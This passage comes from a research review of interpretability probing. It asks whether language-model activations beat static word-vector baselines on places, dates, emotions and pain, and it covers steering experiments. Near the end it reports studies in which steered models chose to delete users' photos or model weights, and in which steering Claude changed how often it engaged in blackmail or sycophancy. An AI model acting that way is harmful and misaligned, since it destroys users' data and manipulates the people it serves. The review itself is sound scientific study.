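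Most of Llama-2's local detail for latitude, and about half for longitude, remains after this second subtraction. This is better evidence than the overall R² that Llama-2 encodes something beyond word associations, though static vectors trained on more text, or with one vector per place, might predict more of this detail.

For historical figures, the new probe did no better than the old one. Removing the century changed Llama-2's within-century correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13. A single noisy timeline would produce this pattern, because the same weights would be best both for telling centuries apart and for ordering people within them. Subtracting the static part as well lowered the correlation to 0.03, so the little information Llama-2 has about the order of people within a century overlaps almost entirely with the word vectors.

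### Removing country names from the word vectors

In an earlier test on cities, Barenholtz removed the directions associated with particular kinds of words from the cities' static vectors. The revised paper repeats the test with 33,500 places and a stricter control.

As before, it removes up to 20 directions for each kind of word and trains a new probe. Removing any 20 directions may make the probe less accurate, so Barenholtz compares each kind with 200 sets of random words, matched for number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length. The table shows how much R² fell from its starting values of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

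| Words whose directions were removed | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

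Country names have the largest effect, but random words produce more than half as large an effect on longitude. Words for culture and language have no more effect than random words, which is surprising if static vectors locate places through the languages people speak there. The vectors may also carry that information in other directions, so the probe doesn't need the ones associated with these words.

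The two experiments differ in how much information about country they remove. The first removes only the directions in which the names of countries differ, which lowers the probe's score by about a fifth. "Bavaria" and "Normandy" still differ in the other 280 or so dimensions, and a new probe can use those differences to tell German places from French ones. The second uses the true country of every place to remove all linear trace of country, and the probe loses nearly all of its score. Deleting a concept's most obvious directions is therefore a poor way to find out how much a probe depends on that concept.

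### Comparing whole geometries

Probes test one property at a time. Another approach is to measure how closely the overall similarities between words in one representation match those in another. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations* for 5,000 common English nouns and eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of words from a model's activations, did the same with another representation, and correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs.

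| Compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The models also shared many more close neighbours with one another than with fastText. On average, about half of a word's five nearest neighbours in one model were also among its five nearest in another, compared with 15% for fastText. Even 15% is far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

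Static embeddings' lack of context cannot fully explain why they differ from the newer language models, because BERT is contextual and resembles those models even less than fastText does. The models also received identical prompts, which may have made their activations more similar. When Schiekiera and colleagues instead averaged each word's activations over 50 natural sentences, the agreement between models fell to 0.57 and the correlation with fastText fell to 0.15.

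In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found a similar gap when they compared 23 language models with each other and with Word2Vec and GloVe. They put about 300 words into prompts such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of [word]". They measured alignment using centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities and ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to rotation and scale). Most pairs of language models stayed above 0.7 at matching depths. Alignment with the static embeddings was much lower, especially for words with few close neighbours in Word2Vec. It also fell when they shuffled which words appeared in which prompts.

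Hu and colleagues conclude that the shared geometry cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics. The comparison does not establish this, because Word2Vec and GloVe are only two ways of compressing those statistics, and they were trained on different text from the language models. The comparison does show that these particular static vectors are a poor substitute for a language model's overall geometry.

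Static vectors can still be a good substitute for a model's activations in a particular probe, even when the two are not very similar overall. Overall similarity mostly reflects the directions in which the activations vary most, while a probe can rely on directions in which they vary much less. In Barenholtz's experiment, the static vectors predicted at most a third of the variance in the activations, but that portion accounted for more than half of the probe's score. Low overall alignment is therefore not a reason to leave out a static baseline.

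Static embeddings and language models also share some finer structure. Researchers had found that in language models, the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept, and had explained this pattern by its usefulness. Nava and Wyart got the same pattern from vectors built only from a formula in which co-occurrence falls with distance in the concept hierarchy. However, they compared these vectors with Gemma's output vectors, which are also fixed for each token, so the result provides little evidence about activations that depend on context.

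### How far context moves a word

All these comparisons involve differences between words. Static vectors are even more limited when the same word appears in different sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) collected a word's activations from many sentences and measured how much of their variance the best single static vector could explain. The average was less than 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This is compatible with the much larger overlap in Barenholtz's experiment, which presented each name once, without a sentence, so context could not change its representation.

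The word "May" is a simple example of what context adds. Its static embedding mixes the month with the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the activations for the twelve months formed a better circle with each successive layer.

Hu and colleagues measured such shifts for about 1,000 words by subtracting each word's activation in a neutral prompt from its activation in a more specific one. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in the shifts, but words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Similarities between the shifts in one model also helped predict the shifts of held-out words in other models. So what context adds has its own structure, which different models partly share.

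Adler and colleagues use a model's own average behaviour as the baseline. For each attention head, they calculate the output it would produce with its average attention between tokens, and subtract this from its actual output. The remainder, which they call the mean-field deviation, measures how much the head responds to the particular text. It tended to be larger when the answer depended more on examples in the prompt. Because the baseline comes from the same model, differences in training text or vector length cannot explain the remainder, as they can when the baseline is Word2Vec.

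## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

In September 2026, researchers reported that 25 language models represent pain separately from related unpleasant states such as fear. An independent review found that keywords fell well short of reproducing this result and concluded that the models' success was not lexical. Averaged Word2Vec and GloVe vectors then did much better than the keywords on the same sentences. This stronger baseline made a lexical explanation much more plausible, even though the models' scores had not changed.

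### Eight baselines

The table lists the common baselines roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What the predictor has to go on | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or commonest answer | How often each answer occurs | Guessing from those frequencies |
| Shuffled labels or random vectors | Nothing that links items to their answers | A score produced by the probe or the test procedure alone |
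| Untrained network | The words and their order, mixed by random weights | An effect of the network's wiring without any learning |
| Keyword counts | The words or letters in the text | Recognising words from the labelled examples |
| The model's own input embeddings | The model's fixed vector for each token | Information present before the first layer |
| Averaged static vectors | Each word's associations in a separate corpus | Word associations, as far as these vectors record them |
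| Entity vectors | The associations of the correct person or place | The associations of a correctly identified item |
| Group label | The true country or century | Merely sorting items into the right groups |

Even the simplest baseline has to be chosen carefully. In one of Barenholtz's test sets, guessing at random among the twelve emotions is right 8.3% of the time, but always guessing the most frequent emotion is right 11.2% of the time.

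Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) used ten tests of sentence properties in *Probing with Noise*, and random vectors had an AUC of about 0.50 on each. Averaged GloVe vectors reached 0.86 for the tense of the main verb and 0.95 for sentence length, but 0.50 for detecting two neighbouring words in the wrong order, because an average ignores order. A language model that scored 0.86 on tense would therefore do much better than random vectors but only match averaged GloVe vectors.

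Untrained networks are strong baselines. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are more detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. An LSTM with random weights came within 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

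Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network only preserved the identity of nearby words, and that the probe memorised which combinations of words went with which tags. Two results support this. Probes identified nearby words more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one. And when the tagging probe was trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. With the same cut in labelled data, the best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. So the same baseline can be strong or weak depending on how many labelled examples the probe has.

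In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used random networks to combine pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors. On average across ten tasks, the best random network scored only 1.7 points below InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that most of the power of such systems came from good word vectors.

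Keyword counts and input embeddings are more demanding baselines for current models. Bollepally and colleagues ran both in their test of ten emotions with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Averaged input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Best layer | 63.6% |

Compared with shuffled labels, the model appears to contribute 53 points. Compared with either lexical baseline, its layers contribute nine.

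A model whose layers do no better than its input embeddings on a probe may still have learned a lot, because training shapes those embeddings too. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa into 200 clusters and listed 67 whose members clearly had related meanings, including separate clusters for countries, cities, years and words like "frustration" and "sadness". Input embeddings are the right baseline for measuring what the layers add, but comparing against them understates what the whole model has learned from text.

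The order of the baselines in the table can also change. Garg's letter counts, trained on tens of thousands of labelled names, predicted dates of death better than averaged static vectors. On the pain sentences, with only 200 examples, static vectors clearly outperform keywords.

### Sentences about pain

For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 short first-person sentences in ten categories of twenty. Five categories describe physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, where cognitive pain means sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other five are controls that either share something with pain, such as fear, anger or a harmless bodily sensation, or are neutral. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers took the activation at the last token. They made two versions of the set. S1 uses a rigid template in which only a word or two changes,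 and S2 uses natural wording.

The pain direction starts as v, the average activation of the pain sentences minus that of the controls. The directions that account for half of the variance among the controls are then removed from v, since they mostly reflect differences unrelated to pain. For example, if the averages are (4, 3) for pain and (1, 1) for the controls, v is (3, 2). If the controls vary mainly in their first number, removing that direction leaves (0, 2), so only the second number counts towards a sentence's score.

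Barenholtz followed the same recipe with averaged static vectors. All of the scores below are AUCs for held-out first-person sentences.

| | Natural wording (S2) | Template (S1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and other surface features, best result | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

The keyword result comes from the independent review, whose conclusion that the separation is not lexical holds only for surface features. A keyword classifier trained on a sentence about a knife gains nothing from it when the test sentence mentions a blade instead. Static vectors for "knife" and "blade" are similar, so what a probe learns about one word carries over to the other. This transfer matters a great deal with only about 160 training sentences.

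The remaining gap between fastText and the median language model looks larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. The median language model has an AUC of 0.98 on the natural sentences, and fastText closes about 60% of the gap between the keywords and that model. An AUC of 0.98 means that the model puts 2 in 100 pairs of a pain sentence and a control in the wrong order, while fastText gets 12 wrong and the keywords get 27 wrong. The static vectors therefore recover much of the signal, but they are still clearly worse than the median language model, with six times as many errors.

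The ranking of the three static embeddings means little. With 100 pain sentences and 100 controls, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.025, nearly as large as the difference between GloVe and fastText.

### Separating pain from fear

A direction for pain might only represent distress in general. In the first version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues argued against this by showing that the pain direction had little similarity to directions for fear and negative emotion. They later showed that the result depended heavily on what they subtracted.

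The choice of controls can change whether two concepts look related. Suppose pain sentences have the vector d + p, fear sentences d + f, and neutral sentences zero, where d stands for distress, p and f stand for what is specific to pain and fear, and d, p and f are perpendicular unit vectors. If we subtract the neutral average from both, the pain and fear directions are d + p and d + f, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Now suppose we instead subtract from pain the average of a control set that is half fear sentences and half neutral ones. The pain direction becomes d/2 + p − f/2. Its dot product with the fear direction, still d + f, is ½ − ½ = 0, so pain and fear now seem unrelated, although the sentences are the same.

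The real directions show the same pattern, in static vectors as well as in language models:

| Similarity to the pain direction | Original method | Neutral sentences subtracted throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, language models | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Fear, static vectors | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Negative emotion, language models | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Negative emotion, static vectors | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

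Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a large component with other unpleasant states but also has a distinct one. This is a fair reading of the numbers, but it is equally true of averaged word vectors, so it is not evidence of anything that requires a language model.

Static vectors also pass a test with sentences that describe an injury but state that it does not hurt. On a scale where pain sentences score about +0.7, these sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3 in the language models and between −0.67 and −0.07 with static vectors. An average of word vectors cannot connect "no" with "pain", so the lower scores must come from the individual words in these sentences. Passing this test therefore does not show that a model has understood the negation.

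### Where the language models lead on pain

Other tests separate language models from static embeddings more clearly. Both of the pain directions that Tagliabue and colleagues extracted from each language model distinguished pain from intense positive experiences. The static direction from the natural sentences did so only weakly (AUC of 0.66 to 0.71), and the one from the template sentences was close to chance. The pain direction was also more similar to sadness in the language models (0.38) than in the static vectors (0.10 to 0.19).

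Barenholtz's work prompted Tagliabue and colleagues to publish their own comparison with static embeddings in October 2026. They got almost the same scores for separating pain from controls, 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences. But the pain directions from natural and template sentences were much more similar in the language models (cosine similarity 0.61) than in the static embeddings (0.14 to 0.30). The language models' directions therefore depended less on the wording of the examples, which makes them better evidence of a general concept.

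They also scored 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or rejecting its work. In others, the user is suffering. The rest are ordinary requests and chat. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. With the four static embeddings, the differences were 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44.

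Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that statistical correlations between words alone cannot explain this difference. Their results rule out averages of these particular word vectors as an explanation, but such averages are a weak baseline because they barely reflect who is doing what to whom. For example, "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" differ by only one word. When the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users directed the abuse at themselves, the score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of abuse. Its rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. The target of the insult clearly affects the score, and the wording probably accounts for much of the remaining rise.

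The study did not include a random network like those of Wieting and Kiela. Such a network would be a better baseline for this test because it would preserve word order without having learned anything about how context changes meaning.

One of the study's more striking findings also appears with static embeddings. Conversations in which the user is in physical pain scored lowest of all 21 categories in the language models, and Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less to a system without a body. With static embeddings, the same category ranked between 16th and last. They attribute the two results to different causes, because language models give a pain sentence a much lower score when it is about someone else, and static embeddings mostly do not. That may be right, but the low ranking alone is not good evidence for the suggestion about bodies.

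### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write twelve stories for every combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all. To find an emotion's direction, they took the average activation over its stories, subtracted the average over the others, and removed the main variation found in neutral dialogues. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym in the stories, so that the directions would reflect concepts instead of words.

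Banning the emotion word from a story still leaves the words that usually accompany the emotion. In one story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Static vectors can place such a story near "desperate" even if the word never appears.

Barenholtz could not test this on the original stories because Sofroniew and colleagues had not released them. Instead, Barenholtz used 709 of the stories about twelve emotions that Foluso Ogunlana had generated with the same prompt and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The test stories covered 25 topics that did not appear in training. Barenholtz also tried a direction made without any stories, by taking the static vector for the emotion's name and subtracting the average vector for the other eleven names.

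| | AUC, from stories | AUC, from the name | Correct emotion, from stories | Correct emotion, from the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 42% | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48% | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51% | 31% |

A single word's vector can thus identify an emotion three to four times as often as guessing would, in stories that avoid that word. Results were similar for text written by people. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the static vectors had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82, and excluding every comment that contained one of 244 emotion-related words lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

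These results show that banning the emotion word does not rule out a lexical explanation. They do not show how far ahead of the baseline Claude is, because Barenholtz did not run a language model on Ogunlana's stories. The new test may be easier than the original, because twelve emotions are easier to tell apart than 171 and a small model may write more predictable stories. It may also be harder, because Barenholtz had at most 91 stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study. The design of *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) could separate such effects. Two models each write a set of stories, and the researchers run both models on both sets.

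Hollowell (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and computed the emotion directions in another model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. As a baseline, Hollowell did the same calculation on the averaged input embeddings.

For each representation, Hollowell found the two directions along which the 171 emotions differ most and compared them with human ratings of 45 emotions. The first direction's correlation with pleasantness rose from 0.48 in the input embeddings to 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. The second direction's correlation with intensity rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Many close relationships between emotions were already present in the input embeddings. For instance, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 there and 0.99 later.

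Hollowell concludes that the network's layers have to create the representation of intensity, but the test does not quite establish this. It checks only whether intensity is the second-largest difference between the emotions, and a probe could find intensity in a smaller difference. Hollowell notes that earlier researchers had recovered human emotion ratings from static embeddings, although only pleasantness stood out among the largest differences. The layers certainly make intensity more prominent. Training a probe on the input embeddings would show how much information about intensity the layers add.

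The test by Bollepally and colleagues is the clearest comparison on emotion because the language model and both lexical baselines received the same descriptions. The model's nine-point lead varied between pairs of emotions. It distinguished "furious" from "grateful" 98.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for word counts. It distinguished "afraid" from "terrified" 60.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% for word counts. Perhaps no method could do much better on that second pair, since people may choose between the two labels almost arbitrarily.

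The pain study and the emotion study both have evidence beyond decoding. Both teams also changed the models' behaviour by adding these directions to the activations, and no static baseline can reproduce or explain that effect.

### What makes the comparison unfair

A static embedding and a language model differ in many ways besides whether they use context. Some of these differences favour the language model, and others favour the static vectors.

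The amount of training text can favour either the static vectors or the language model. Word2Vec was trained on far more text than BERT, but Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, more than 300 times as many as the version of GloVe that Barenholtz used. The fairest solution is to train static vectors on the language model's own training text, which should be feasible for Pythia because much of its text is still public.

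Static vectors can look better than they are if researchers drop names that contain no known word and then compare the result with a language model's score on all names. Barenholtz avoided this by scoring both on the same items. Restricting the items made little difference for Llama-2, whose R² was 0.87 for all places and 0.88 for those that GloVe covers. But static vectors can also be at a disadvantage on covered names, because a name counts as covered if even one of its words is in the vocabulary. The vector for a lake may represent only the word "Lake".

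Language models usually have an advantage over static embeddings because their vectors have more dimensions. In Wieting and Kiela's tests, a classifier using averaged 300-dimensional word vectors identified question types with 81.5% accuracy. Randomly projecting the same word vectors to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 88.8%, not far below InferSent's 90.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend a baseline with as many dimensions as the encoder. The number of dimensions matters much less for predicting places and dates, where compressing Llama-2's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300 lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

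How researchers combine the tokens of a name matters more. Barenholtz tried two versions of Llama-2's own input embeddings as a baseline for year of death. R² was 0.31 with the last token and 0.52 with the average over all tokens. Llama-2's best layer scored 0.78, so its layers appear to add 0.47 over the first baseline and 0.26 over the second. For places, the last token did nearly as well as the average. Many place names end in a token that suggests a region, and one of the clusters that Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa contains endings such as "ville" and "ford".

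Language models have dozens of layers to probe, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Bollepally and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a layer, which scored 65.6% there and 63.6% on new items. With 800 test items, that drop could be chance, but we would also expect a drop after choosing the layer with the best score. Barenholtz chose layers for places and dates on a separate validation set. Tagliabue and colleagues report that they never used the same pain sentence both to choose a layer and to score it. Picking the best of several static embeddings after seeing their test scores would similarly inflate the baseline, which would be unfair to the language model.

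Methods score higher on easier items, so comparing methods tested on different items can be misleading. Llama-2's R² for places is about 0.2 higher on places that have an entity vector than on the rest. Comparing the entity vectors' score of 0.79 with a published score for the full dataset would therefore make the vectors look better than they are.

The number of labelled examples can also change the verdict. A small training set favours representations that already group similar words together, while a large one favours methods that can memorise. Running the probe and its baselines on several training sizes would show whether a lead depends on size. Bollepally and colleagues varied the size for their probe, and its accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320, but they report the word-count baseline only for the full set.

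### A rule for reporting results

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to the score of static embeddings on the same items, then describe the size and kind of the language model's advantage. Describing the kind means saying whether the model only refines the sorting that word associations already support or has a different type of structure.

The first part is easy to justify because static embeddings are free, run in minutes and need no access to the language model. In the pain study, they also overturned a conclusion that keywords had seemed to support. The rule would also encourage researchers to publish their test items, which others need to run the comparison.

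One static embedding is not enough as a baseline. GloVe and fastText differed by 0.08 in R² on year of death, and letter counts predicted it better than either. Studies should ideally report a keyword or spelling classifier, the averaged input embeddings and at least two static embeddings, and compare the language model with the strongest of these baselines.

Researchers should also report a language model's advantage over a baseline using more than one metric. On pain, the gap between fastText and a typical language model looks small in AUC but larger in the number of errors. On places, the gap between the entity vectors and Llama-2 likewise looks small in R² but larger in median error.

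The kind of advantage Llama-2 has is much harder to judge. Barenholtz argues that its lead on places lies mostly in putting them in the right country, which richer word associations might also achieve. But coordinates vary almost entirely between countries, so even a model that located every place perfectly would get most of its lead that way. Within continents, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.80 and GloVe's at 0.33, but this doesn't establish that Llama-2 has a better map, because a predictor given only the country reaches 0.92.

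For the second part of the rule to work, researchers need to decide in advance what result would count as a different kind of structure. The most promising test, suggested by Barenholtz, uses items whose facts conflict with their word associations. The rewritten insults come close to this test because they change the target while keeping almost the same words. A baseline that only averages word vectors therefore has almost no information for detecting the change, yet most of the language models responded to it.

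## Whether models use what a probe finds

A language model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a code for a city's country and the city's latitude, and the later layers use only the country code. A probe could recover the latitude perfectly, but changing the latitude wouldn't affect the model's output. To find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to edit the activation and see whether the output changes.

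Static vectors have no behaviour to change, so they can't serve as a baseline for experiments that edit a model's activations and check whether its answers change. If we moved the vector for "Florence" towards "Queensland", the nearest-neighbour rule would return "Queensland", but only because it computes its answer directly from the vector. In a language model, many layers lie between the edited activation and the answer, so the edit may not affect the answer. Barenholtz therefore treats such experiments as outside what a static baseline can test.

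### Changing the year in an answer

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B for numeric facts, such as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. For each of six properties, they fitted a probe on 1,000 well-known people or places to predict the number the model gave, right or wrong. They used partial least squares, a kind of regression that finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with that number. Seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91.

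They then added varying amounts of a single direction to the activations in and around the name, across five neighbouring layers, and asked again. The table shows the answers for Popper and the German town of Zittau. A strength of 1 is the highest they tried.

| Strength of the push | Popper's year of birth | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 (no change) | 1902 | 40,000 |
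| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers change in the right direction, but in jumps. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model defaults to numbers common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

For 100 new items per property, they used a rank correlation to measure how consistently a stronger push produced a larger number, where 1 means it always did. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Properties with higher probe scores didn't always show stronger effects. Elevation had by far the lowest R² (0.43) but one of the strongest effects, while longitude had a weaker effect despite an R² of at least 0.79.

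One explanation is that some of these directions raise numbers in general. Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed the year of death the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be a reasonable inference, since people born later usually die later. But in Llama-2-7B, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. For the 13B model, Heinzerling and Inui report a wider gap, 0.85 against 0.58, although an average of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with their figures for longitude and population. If a direction raises whatever number the model is about to give, the model does use it, but the direction doesn't represent time specifically.

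*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* describes a more specific test, on the release years that Llama-2-7B gives for songs, films and books. The method first fits a curve through the activations, with a point φ(z) for each year z. To steer the model towards year z, it adds a multiple of that point to the activation x at the last token of the title:

x ← x + 100 · φ(z)

The experiment covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, with target years from 1950 on and edits at each of the 32 layers. It measured success as the probability that the model's answer was a year within two years of the target. The paper reports "some success". The model still nearly always gave a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. A direction that only raised numbers would shift every date by some amount rather than bring works from different decades to the same year.

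The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Yet probes predict dates about as well from the later layers as from the middle ones. By layer 20, attention has presumably already copied the date to the position where the model writes its answer, so the copy at the title no longer affects the answer. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be one where the model no longer uses the information. Similarly, in Tagliabue and colleagues' work on pain, the layer that best separated their sentences was too late for steering, so they added the direction at an earlier one.

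### Moving a city

The evidence for places is weaker. The study of release years also found a map of the United States in Llama-2-7B, but it steered only the dates. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to move cities in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They gave the model a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and checked whether the next token was right. At layer 12, they changed the activation of the name's last token in 80 small steps that either reduced a coordinate probe's error, bringing the city closer to its true position, or increased it.

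| Direction of the edit | Change in correct answers | Change in correct answers among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Away from the true position | −49.6 points | −69.8 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representation, and suggest that it gained so little from corrected coordinates because it was already near its best. But the drop of about 50 points took accuracy nearly to zero, so the model must have been right only about half the time at first. Correcting the coordinates fixed fewer than 1 in 200 of its errors. Some of those errors may have nothing to do with geography, for example if the model wrote "the" before "United Kingdom". Even so, a model that worked out countries from coordinates should have gained more.

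The collapse in the other direction may occur because the edits push the activation so far that later layers fail on it, whatever it encodes. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the truth shrinks the error by a fixed percentage, and each step away increases it by the same percentage. If that is 5%, then 80 steps reduce an error of 10 degrees to 10 × 0.95⁸⁰ = 0.2 degrees, or increase it to 10 × 1.05⁸⁰ = 496 degrees, which is too large for any location on Earth. Random edits of the same size would test this explanation, but Chen and colleagues report none for this experiment.

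A related experiment did include random noise. In it, a separate classifier named the country from the model's last layer. Noise made no difference to accuracy, while edits towards the true position raised it and edits away from it lowered it. Moving Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, though not enough to change the answer. This is better evidence that position and country are connected inside GPT-Neo. However, the classifier is itself a kind of probe, and the result could occur even if the model didn't store coordinates. If it stored only countries, a coordinate probe would have to rely on the directions that distinguish them, so editing along the probe's directions would change the country anyway.

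### Steering with pain and emotion

The 2026 studies of pain and emotion tested behaviour more thoroughly. Tagliabue and colleagues had all 25 models continue 50 bland texts ending in "I feel:", such as one about putting an object in a drawer, while adding their pain direction to the models. Without steering, the models described various moods but not distress. As steering grew stronger, they wrote about feeling trapped or lost, then about being worthless or a failure. At the highest strengths, most produced repetition or nonsense. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of texts from instruction-tuned models and 0.8% from base models. Hardly any text mentioned the body.

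This is weak evidence of anything like pain, because adding almost any direction makes a model use the words associated with it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a follow-up from November 2026, found even less talk of pain. None of the 160 completions across all directions contained words for physical pain. Words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in 3, 9 and 10 of 10 completions at three increasing strengths. The sadness direction had a similar but weaker effect, and the fear direction and a random direction had almost none. At the highest strength, 6 of the 10 matching completions used the words in lists that the model wrote itself, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

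Vocabulary is a less likely explanation for changes in the models' choices. Tagliabue and colleagues gave three Qwen 2.5 models extra training to stop them from replying that an AI feels no pain, then had them choose between buttons. The steered models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. When the 32B model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Steering left its accuracy on factual questions at about 69%, so it had not simply broken the model. Steering with fear or random directions of the same size led to far fewer harmful choices.

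The pain direction clearly affects what these models do, but not quite as we would expect pain to. An animal in pain tries to make it stop, whereas the models pressed harmful buttons even when doing so offered them nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly disrupts the avoidance of harm. Steering a model towards writing "I am a bad person" may also lead it to make the choices of a bad person. The label "pain" comes from the sentences that the researchers used to build the direction, and steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing that its label is right.

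Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion directions changes how often it engages in blackmail or sycophancy. They call these "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything. Barenholtz reproduced much of the decoding in both studies with word vectors, but considers steering among the likeliest places to find evidence about the models themselves, along with Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios that change a single quantity and keep nearly the same wording.

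### What only context can supply

A word's static vector is the same in every sentence. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's representations of the months form a circle, which improved from layer to layer only when the month names followed the words "The month of the year is". When the names stood alone, "May" stayed out of place at every layer.

Averaging static vectors cannot produce this improvement. If c is the sum of the vectors for the six added words and m is the vector for a month, the average is (c + m)/7. Averaging therefore shifts all twelve months by the same amount and shrinks the distances between them by the same factor, so they form the same shape and "May" is as misplaced as before. Gemma must have used the sentence to determine which meaning of "May" was intended.

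Positions that exist only in a prompt look like an even stronger case, since no corpus records where an imaginary cup is. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Their probes identified the relation almost perfectly. In the few dimensions that best separate the relations, the activation for "above and right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right" (cosine similarity 0.99), but in the full activations the similarity was only 0.39. They then added the direction for a relation to the model's activations just before it said where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 trials, and the success rate ranged from 100% for "above", "below" and "left" to 5% for "behind".

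But averaged word vectors would probably pass both decoding tests. The word "above" is in the sentence, so its vector is in the average, and the average for a sentence with both "above" and "right" necessarily includes the sum of their vectors. The steering may only have made the model more likely to say "above", without changing where it represented the cup. A question with a different word as its answer, such as which object is closer to the floor, would be a more convincing test.

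### The argument from Word2Vec

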